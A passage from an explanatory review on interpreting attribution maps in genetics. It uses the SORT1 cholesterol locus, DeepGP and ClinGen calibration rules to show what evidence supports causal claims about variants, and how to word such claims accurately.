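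At *CITED4*, the four variants also had PIPs of 0.133 to 0.181 for the number of neutrophils, a type of white blood cell. With equal priors, the highest product was 0.25 × 0.181 = 0.045, below the cutoff. With the model's weights and the same neutrophil data, it was 0.956 × 0.181 = 0.173, so *CITED4* became a candidate gene for neutrophil count.

A low value is weak evidence that the signals differ. If a single variant affects both expression and the trait but is in perfect LD with three others, equal priors give each of the four a probability of 0.25 for each signal, so the product is only 0.0625. A high value doesn't prove that the gene is responsible, because one variant can alter the expression of several genes, of which only one may matter for the disease. Wang and colleagues tested their method in regions where a protein-changing variant had already implicated a gene. About 56% of the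 genes it prioritised were the expected ones, compared with 53% with equal priors, and it found only about 5% of all the expected genes.

### From association to mechanism at SORT1

Few common variants have been studied as thoroughly as rs12740374, which lies in a region of chromosome 1 containing the genes *CELSR2*, *PSRC1* and *SORT1*. *Sorting through the extensive and confusing roles of sortilin in metabolic disease* (Mitok, Keller and Attie, 2022) describes the region's association with LDL cholesterol as the strongest in the human genome. (LDL, or low-density lipoprotein, is a particle that carries cholesterol in the blood and is unrelated to LD.) The region is also associated with heart attacks.

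The GWAS linked the region to cholesterol. *SuRFing the genomics wave* describes how fine-mapping in about 20,000 people of European descent narrowed the signal to 22 variants. The six with the strongest associations lay within 6,100 letters of non-coding DNA, and statistics alone had not shown which of them was responsible.

According to *Mapping Novel Pathways in Cardiovascular Disease Using eQTL Data*, a SNP in the region was associated with the expression of all three genes there. In 62 liver samples, people with two copies of the less common allele had more than 12 times as much *SORT1* RNA as people with none, while fat tissue showed no such difference. These measurements identified the liver as a relevant tissue and suggested some candidate genes, but they couldn't show which SNP was causal, because SNPs linked to the causal one are also associated with expression.

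In *From noncoding variant to phenotype via SORT1 at the 1p13 cholesterol locus*, Musunuru and colleagues (2010) used reporter and protein-binding assays to single out one variant, rs12740374. Its less common allele creates a binding site for C/EBP proteins, which activate genes in the liver. LDL cholesterol fell when they increased *Sort1*, the mouse version of *SORT1*, in mouse livers and rose when they reduced it. This matches the human data, in which the allele that raises *SORT1* expression is associated with lower cholesterol.

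Earlier experiments had not shown what rs12740374 does in its normal place in the genome. The assays had tested it outside its chromosome, and the mouse experiments had changed the gene, not the variant. The allele that creates a C/EBP site in humans doesn't create one in mice. *Interrogation of the Atherosclerosis-Associated SORT1 (Sortilin 1) Locus With Primary Human Hepatocytes* (2018) used CRISPR on liver cells from people with one copy of each allele. Targeting the less common allele lowered *SORT1* expression, and so did targeting it in the livers of mice that carried the human region. The edits disrupted the allele rather than replacing it with the other one, but the results are strong evidence that the sequence raises *SORT1* expression in its natural surroundings. Liver-like cells grown from stem cells reproduced the natural difference in expression poorly, so an experiment in those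 cells alone could easily have missed the effect.

How *SORT1* affects cholesterol is less settled. Mitok and colleagues describe a study by Kjolby and colleagues, published at almost the same time as the 2010 paper, in which mice without *Sort1* had 65% less LDL cholesterol on a fatty diet, the opposite of what the human data predict. Dozens of later experiments also disagree. *Sortilin restricts secretion of apolipoprotein B-100 by hepatocytes* (Conlon, Schneider and colleagues, 2022) offers a partial explanation. Liver cells without the gene released more of the protein that LDL particles are built around, but only under metabolic stress. However, a fatty diet also puts mice under metabolic stress, so this does not explain Kjolby and colleagues' result.

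The other two genes may also affect LDL cholesterol. Mitok and colleagues cite an analysis in which higher expression of each of the three genes was associated with lower LDL cholesterol. This is hard to interpret because the same variants raise the expression of all three, so a gene with no effect on LDL cholesterol would also look protective. Protein-changing variants give clearer evidence. *Missense variants in SORT1 are associated with LDL-C in an Amish population* reports one in *SORT1* that is associated with LDL cholesterol and is not in LD with rs12740374. Since rs12740374 can't explain that association, *SORT1* itself probably affects LDL cholesterol in people.

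An attribution map could have helped at one step, choosing which SNP to test first. In a model that predicts cholesterol from genotypes, any of the linked SNPs might have had the highest attribution score. But a sequence model trained on liver data would probably have shown a C/EBP pattern in one allele of rs12740374 and not the other, which would have been a good reason to start with that SNP. The model's estimate of the effect's size might still have been badly wrong, as AlphaGenome's seem to be for this enhancer. No map of molecular predictions could have connected *SORT1* to cholesterol or heart attacks.

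### Experiments are indirect too

Laboratory experiments are also proxies for what happens in patients. A reporter assay removes a variant from its natural context, and an edited cell can't reproduce a whole patient. *SORT1* shows that these limits matter in practice. But experiments and population studies go wrong for different reasons. LD can't affect a comparison of two fragments that differ by one letter. An association in hundreds of thousands of people, in turn, doesn't depend on the artificial setting of a reporter assay. When an experiment and a population study agree on a variant, a shared error is therefore much less likely than when two statistical analyses of the same cohort agree.

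The gain from an experiment is limited, however. Suppose six variants each have a PIP of 1/6, and a reporter assay detects 60% of causal variants but also gives a positive result for 10% of harmless ones (both figures are invented). If exactly one of the six tests positive, its probability of being causal rises from 0.17 to 0.73, which leaves a 27% chance that the assay missed the causal variant and picked out a harmless one. If only the variant with the highest attribution score were tested, a positive result would raise its probability to just 0.55, because its neighbours' effects would still be unknown.

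A claim about disease usually needs both experiments in edited cells and an association in patients, because the experiments cannot show that a variant affects a disease and the association does not identify which DNA letter is responsible. The table shows what different combinations of evidence can support.

| Evidence | What it supports |
| --- | --- |
| High score from a sequence model | A hypothesis about a molecular effect |
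| Alleles differ in a reporter assay | An effect on that fragment's activity in that cell type |
| Fine-mapped eQTL, and the alleles also differ in a reporter assay | A probable effect on the gene's expression in people |
| Exact edit changes expression in relevant cells | An effect on the gene's expression in those cells |
| Disease association that survives correction for ancestry, with a small credible set | A probable effect on the disease from at least one variant in the set |
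| The same association, an exact edit with an effect, and no effect from the other variants in the set | A probable effect of that variant on the disease |
| All of that, plus separate human evidence that the gene affects the disease | A probable effect on the disease through that gene |

A claim about disease doesn't always require a known mechanism. If a study has sequenced the whole region, accounted for ancestry and family relatedness, and found a variant with no closely correlated neighbours and a posterior inclusion probability (PIP) near 1, it has good evidence that the variant affects the disease, even if nobody knows which gene is involved.

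## How to word what an attribution map shows

Readers usually learn what an attribution map shows from the sentences that describe it. If a draft reads "this variant contributes to the predicted risk", deleting "predicted" changes a statement about the network into a claim about the disease. The accurate wording depends on what the researchers tested, and most researchers test very little.

### What most papers do now

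Zhou, Huang and Li surveyed current practice for *Position*, which also compared maps with annotated binding sites. They searched abstracts in Web of Science, a database of scientific literature, for terms from genomics, machine learning and interpretability, and found 3,575 papers from 2010 to 2025. They used a language model, Gemini 3 Flash, to record the interpretation methods, the checks on their results, the number of successful examples and any mention of failure from each full text, and then to check its answers against the text. One of the researchers examined 100 randomly chosen papers by hand and agreed with 98% of the model's entries.

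Researchers used a single interpretation method in 86% of the papers. In nearly half, they relied on looking at the output and judging whether it made sense. Only 2.81%, or about 100 papers, included laboratory experiments to test the interpretation. Most showed one to three successful examples and did not mention whether others had failed.

Three good examples are easy to find even when a method usually fails. If a method highlighted the right binding site in only 5% of sequences, a researcher who looked at 60 maps could expect to find three correct ones.

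The percentages are approximate. The search also covered work on proteins and gene expression, so practice may differ for maps of genetic variants. The model's classification of the validation type differed from the human checker's in 4 of the 100 papers, which is a large error rate for estimating something as rare as laboratory tests. But laboratory tests would still be rare even if the true percentage were twice as high.

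*Position* proposes three tiers of evaluation, according to the effort they take:

| Effort | Recommended practice |
| --- | --- |
| Low (for every study) | Apply at least three different kinds of method and measure their agreement. Compare the scores with random ones and with maps of shuffled sequences. Set numerical criteria before looking at the maps. Report results for all test samples and explain the choice of examples. |
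| Moderate | Mask the top-scoring inputs, or keep only those, and compare the effect with that of a random choice. Repeat the tests on different kinds of sequence and at different levels of model confidence. |
| High | Run laboratory tests on a random sample that covers the whole range of scores. Register the sample in advance, include controls and publish every result. |

The low tier alone would improve most papers. But *Position* advises researchers to stop if the methods strongly disagree, which is too strict. In the small network from the section on attribution scores, saliency and Shapley values ranked the two variants in opposite orders, though both described the network correctly. Sarpong and Commey suggest first checking that the methods explain the same output, use the same baseline and treat absent inputs the same way, and then measuring each method's approximation error. Only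 disagreement that remains after these checks is a warning sign.

Agreement can also be misleading. If the causal variant is missing from the data, three faithful methods will all highlight the same tag.

The high tier is the most useful for causal claims because it includes low-scoring variants. Suppose 6 of 20 high-scoring variants change a gene's expression in the laboratory, and so do 5 of 20 low-scoring ones. The scores barely distinguish variants that change expression from those that don't, but a paper that tested only the 20 high-scoring variants could report six successes.

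### A ladder of claims

The table lists five claims that people make from attribution maps, starting with the one most directly about the network. The example sentences describe an invented variant V and gene G.

| Claim | Model sentence | Evidence it needs |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The model's output depends on this variant | "Replacing V with its average dosage lowers this network's predicted risk of stroke by 0.3 percentage points on average." | The trained network, a stated baseline and a comparison with randomly chosen variants |
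| Models of this kind rely on this region | "Twenty networks trained with different seeds all gave the region around V a high total score." | Retraining with new seeds and new samples of people, with signed scores added up over the region |
| The region is associated with the disease | "Variants in this region are associated with stroke after correction for ancestry." | A test with a known false-positive rate, such as a GWAS, and replication in other people |
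| This variant probably alters a molecular measurement | "The T allele of V probably raises the expression of G in liver cells." | An exact edit in those cells, or a reporter assay together with a fine-mapped eQTL |
| This variant affects disease risk | "The T allele of V probably raises the risk of stroke." | An association that survives correction for ancestry and family, plus fine-mapping or experiments that rule out V's neighbours |

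These claims do not all depend on the ones before them. A GWAS can establish an association without any network, and a laboratory can show that a variant changes gene expression even if the variant affects no disease. A network can also rely on a variant that has no association with the disease, as it does when the variant is a suppressor variable.

An attribution score directly supports only the two claims about models. A sequence model's score supports the claim "AlphaGenome predicts that the T allele raises the expression of G", which is weaker than "the T allele probably raises the expression of G". Even for fine-mapped eQTLs, AlphaGenome predicts the wrong direction of effect about one time in five.

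Geneticists already have defined terms for the claims about biology. *Guidelines for investigating causality of sequence variants in human disease* (MacArthur, Manolio and colleagues, 2014) defines an "associated" variant as one that is significantly more common in patients than in matched controls, and a "damaging" variant as one that alters the normal level or biochemical function of a gene or its product. A "pathogenic" variant contributes mechanistically to disease, though it may not be enough to cause it alone. An "implicated" variant has evidence consistent with a pathogenic role, at a stated level of confidence. MacArthur and colleagues warn that strong evidence that a variant is damaging is not enough to implicate it as a cause of disease.

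MacArthur and colleagues defined their terms for rare variants with large effects and excluded the common, small-effect variants that a GWAS typically finds, but the distinctions are still useful for common variants. None of the terms describes a variant that a network relies on, so calling a high-scoring variant "associated" or "implicated" overstates what the score shows, while "high-scoring" is accurate.

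Loose claims that a variant causes disease have been hard to remove from the literature. MacArthur and colleagues cite an analysis of 406 mutations found in the genomes of 104 people and previously published as causes of severe disease. Of these, 122 either were common variants or lacked direct evidence that they cause disease.

### DeepGP as a worked case

DeepGP, a network that predicts eight diseases of the heart, blood vessels and metabolism, is a good test of these distinctions because its paper is more careful than most. Zhu and colleagues kept SNPs with a GWAS p-value below 0.05 and clumped them at an r² of 0.7 within 500,000 letters. They then scored the remaining SNPs with DeepLIFT, using the average dosage as the baseline.

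The paper describes clumping as leaving one independent lead SNP from each block of linked variants. "Independent" is too strong for this threshold, because two neighbouring SNPs with a correlation of up to 0.84 can both stay in the data and share the attribution.

Zhu and colleagues warn that DeepLIFT scores are not evidence of causality. They also point out that the method has no calibrated false-positive rate for biological discovery, and that correlated inputs, the choice of baseline and model uncertainty can all affect the scores.

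Zhu and colleagues also present a role for *PDIA5* in type 2 diabetes only as a hypothesis. The gene's protein takes part in a stress response that other researchers have linked to failing insulin-producing cells. Zhu and colleagues state that they did not check whether nearby variants affect gene expression or protein levels.

A plausible function is weak support even for a hypothesis. MacArthur and colleagues warn of the "narrative potential" of human genomes, meaning that any genome contains many variants that someone could tell a convincing story about. For example, if a gene seems to affect human height, finding that mice without it are small might make the effect more credible, but over 30% of all mouse strains with a disabled gene are small. For *PDIA5*, it would help to know how many genes near randomly chosen SNPs could be linked to diabetes just as plausibly.

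Naming a gene also requires a comparison with chance, because large genes have more opportunities to appear in the results. MacArthur and colleagues describe four studies of autism, covering 945 families, that together found four new mutations in the gene *TTN*. Chance alone would produce about two, because *TTN* has the longest coding sequence of any human gene. Similarly, if an attribution map gives random scores to 100,000 SNPs, a gene containing 50 of them has about a 5% chance of including at least one of the top 100, compared with 0.1% for a gene containing a single SNP.

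The summary parts of the DeepGP paper are less careful. The abstract refers to genes and "signals contributing to the risk of the disease", which is a causal claim, although it describes the new signals as "potential". The methods section has the accurate wording, "SNPs contributing most strongly to risk prediction". The key points also include the claim that DeepLIFT "recovered established risk genes", but DeepLIFT scored SNPs, and the gene names are those of the nearest genes. The established genes that Zhu and colleagues discuss, *PITX2* for atrial fibrillation and *TCF7L2* for type 2 diabetes, were at the top loci in the same GWAS used to choose the network's inputs, so high scores there are expected.

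An accurate sentence for the abstract would be hardly any longer: "The SNPs with the highest attribution scores included some near established risk genes and others that were not significant in our GWAS." These slips are small, and the paper corrects them elsewhere, but many people read only the abstract and key points and will not see the correction.

### Five overclaims and accurate versions

The sentences on the left are invented, but their wording is common.

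| Overclaim | Accurate sentence |
| --- | --- |
| "Variant V drives the risk of type 2 diabetes." | "Replacing V with its average dosage changes the network's predicted risk of type 2 diabetes more than replacing any other variant." |
| "The network identifies 50 risk variants for stroke." | "The 50 highest-scoring variants lie in 31 regions, of which 12 are associated with stroke in an independent GWAS." |
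| "Our map reveals key genes for heart failure." | "The highest-scoring variants are closest to the genes A, B and C. We did not test which genes they affect." |
| "The T allele of V protects against heart attacks." | "Given its other inputs, the network predicts a lower risk of heart attack for people with the T allele of V." |
| "The network discovers an interaction between V and W." | "The network's response to V depends on the dosage of W. An additive effect of an unmeasured variant could produce the same pattern." |

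"Drives" and "protects" describe events in the body, and "identifies" and "discovers" imply that the finding is true. "Key genes" adds a step from variants to genes that the network did not compute. An accurate sentence names the network or the score and says what the researchers did. For a sequence model, it should also name the predicted measurement and the cell type.

Sarpong and Commey list three misstatements they have seen in published work: that a feature caused the prediction, that raising a feature by one unit would change the prediction by the feature's score, and that one feature matters more than another for the underlying phenomenon. They say none of these holds without strong additional assumptions. That is perhaps too strict for the first claim, since changing an input does change the network's output.

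The claim about one-unit changes can be false even as a description of the network. In the two-variant example, Integrated Gradients gave variant 2 a score of 0.6 for a person with two copies. Removing one copy lowered the output by 0.3, and removing both copies lowered it by 1.6. It would therefore be wrong to write that each copy adds 0.3, although variant 2 did receive 0.6 of the total score of 1.6.

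### What a methods section should report

Sarpong and Commey propose a ten-item checklist for any study that uses attribution scores. It covers the model and the output it explains, the definition of a feature, the baseline, the treatment of absent inputs, the path or sampling method, the axioms that hold, the approximation error and random seeds, the results of sanity checks, at least one measure of faithfulness and one of stability, and the known failure modes that apply. They do not present it as an agreed standard. Their worked examples show that a complete report can fit in one paragraph.

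Studies of genetic variants need some further details. The table applies the most important ones to DeepGP, using the main text of the paper.

| What to report | DeepGP |
| --- | --- |
| The model's output and the share of patients in the training data | A probability of disease, with equal numbers of patients and controls in training |
| The choice of variants and the handling of LD | GWAS p-value below 0.05, then clumping at an r² of 0.7 within 500,000 letters |
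| The baseline | The average dosage of each SNP |
| The method of combining scores across people, and whether it keeps their signs | Not stated |
| The agreement between maps from different random seeds | Not stated |
| The correction for ancestry and family | Participants of European ancestry without close relatives, and six ancestry components as inputs |
| Failures | Low scores at several strongly associated loci, and no high scores for variants with frequencies of 1% to 5%, particularly in three of the diseases |

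The share of patients in the training data matters whenever a paper expresses a score as a change in risk. Only 2.5% of the UK Biobank participants had had a stroke, but half of the people in DeepGP's training data for stroke had. A variant that adds 0.1 to the logarithm of the odds raises a predicted risk of 50% by 2.5 percentage points, but a risk of 2.5% by only about 0.26 points. Even if the variant were causal, a reader who took the larger figure as its effect on an ordinary person would overestimate that effect about tenfold.

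Failures are the easiest results to leave out. MacArthur and colleagues ask researchers to publish all the evidence for and against a variant and, wherever possible, to calculate how often a randomly chosen variant or gene would give the same result. For an attribution map, the evidence against should include known loci that scored low, tests in which the map did no better than random scores, and top-ranked variants that lost their rank after retraining. MacArthur and colleagues also warn against treating several prediction methods as independent lines of evidence. If five attribution methods highlight the same variant in one network, they all describe that network, so their agreement adds no evidence about the disease.

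Publishing guidelines does not ensure that researchers follow them. *Whole-Exome Sequencing for the Identification of Genetic Factors*, a systematic review of genetic studies of severe bacterial infections, assessed each study against criteria from the 2014 guidelines and found that none met them all. Journals could require authors to fill in a table like the one above, which would at least show readers what is missing.

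### Clinical rules on computational evidence

Medical genetics has detailed rules for weighing computer predictions. A 2015 standard from the American College of Medical Genetics and Genomics (ACMG) and the Association for Molecular Pathology (AMP) sorts variants into five classes: benign, likely benign, uncertain significance, likely pathogenic and pathogenic. Laboratories choose a class by combining several kinds of evidence, including computer predictions, which are coded PP3 if they suggest that a variant is harmful and BP4 if they suggest that it is harmless.

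The original standard gave predictions only the lowest weight, called "supporting". ClinGen, an organisation that refines these rules, now allows more weight for tools with calibrated thresholds. In *Calibration of additional computational tools expands ClinGen recommendation options for variant classification*, Bergquist, Stenton and colleagues (2025) calibrated three newer tools for missense variants, which change one building block of a protein. Using variants that already had a clinical classification, they estimated the probability that a variant was pathogenic at each level of a tool's score. They then converted the probabilities into points: 1 for supporting evidence, 2 for moderate and 4 for strong.

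The developers of AlphaMissense, one of the three tools, recommended a threshold of 0.564 for a harmful variant. After calibration, Bergquist and colleagues found that a variant needs a score of at least 0.792 to get one point and 0.990 to get four, so a variant with a score of 0.6 would get none. The recommended threshold for another tool, ESM1b, was also too low to count as supporting evidence.

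They also object to the claim that AlphaMissense classifies 32% of all missense variants as "likely pathogenic". In clinical use, a variant needs several kinds of evidence to be classified that way. AlphaMissense's developers used the clinical term for a high score, which is the same mistake as calling a high-scoring SNP "implicated".

ClinGen also tells laboratories to choose one tool in advance, either for the whole laboratory or for each gene. If five tools each flag 5% of harmless variants and their errors are independent, a laboratory that runs all five and picks the most striking result will flag 23% of harmless variants. Real tools make overlapping errors, so the figure would be lower. Researchers who try several attribution methods and show the best-looking map have the same problem. They can follow both ClinGen and *Position* by naming one main method in advance and reporting the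 others as well.

Thresholds for one kind of variant may not suit another. *Calibration of in-frame indel variant effect predictors for clinical variant classification* tested tools for small insertions and deletions, and none met the standard that ClinGen used to recommend missense tools. *Gene- and domain-aware calibration increases the clinical utility of variant effect predictors* sets separate thresholds for individual genes, which can change a variant's points and therefore its class.

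A new version of the standard is in preparation. In *Piloting the Forthcoming ACMG/AMP/CAP/ClinGen Standards for Sequence Variant Classification*, Biesecker, Harrison and colleagues describe a trial in which laboratories classified 30 variants under the draft rules. For one missense variant with only prediction data, all 26 classifications were "likely benign", based on a single point, but 42% of the curators disagreed with the class the rules produced. Another variant with the same description reached "likely pathogenic" with 8 points. The paper does not break down those points, so it is unclear whether the draft gives predictions more weight than the current maximum of 4. ClinGen's *SVCv4 Pilot Calculator*, the online tool for testing the draft, is marked as not for clinical use.

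These rules don't cover a map like DeepGP's. *Next-generation nephrology* notes that the 2015 standard applies to inherited conditions in which a single gene has a large effect, and advises caution with complex traits. A high-scoring SNP for type 2 diabetes therefore gets no PP3 points, and "pathogenic" is the wrong word for it.

But researchers could calibrate attribution scores in a similar way, using a disease simulated on real genotypes. If 12% of the variants in the top-scoring group are causal, researchers can report that about one in eight such variants was causal under the simulated conditions, which is more informative than calling them "promising candidates".

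### Stating a causal aim openly

Avoiding causal words can also mislead. The epidemiologist Miguel Hernán objects that researchers who want to know about causes often write only about associations, which obscures the question they are trying to answer. Geneticists also use vague verbs, such as "link", "prioritise" and "nominate". Readers can take these as causal claims, which the researcher can later deny having made.

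Two studies provide some evidence for the objection. *Consistency of causal claims in observational studies* examined the abstracts of 60 observational studies that *The BMJ* published in 2018. Twelve made inconsistent causal claims, and in nine of those the aim was to evaluate an association but the conclusion was causal. *Hedges, mottes, and baileys* reports an experiment in which people read abstracts of non-experimental research written in either plainly causal or ambiguous statistical language. When the language was ambiguous, they rated the study design and analysis more highly and considered policy recommendations at least as well supported as when it was causal. Neither study involved attribution maps, but both suggest that vague wording does little to prevent causal conclusions.

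*Hedges, mottes, and baileys* recommends Hernán's approach, in which researchers ask the causal question in plain causal language, distinguish it from the procedure they used, and compare results from different kinds of study. The paper warns against simply replacing "predicts" with "causes". Hernán's advice suits studies designed to estimate a causal effect. An attribution score estimates one only under the demanding conditions described earlier, so the question and the procedure usually differ more, and researchers need to explain the difference more fully.

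Researchers using a genotype model could write in the introduction, "We want to find variants that affect the risk of type 2 diabetes." In the methods, they could write, "We ranked variants by how much the network's predictions depend on them. This ranking cannot distinguish a causal variant from its neighbours." They could conclude, "We propose the 20 highest-scoring regions for fine-mapping." If they only want to predict who will become ill, they can state that aim instead, and they have no reason to list genes in the abstract.
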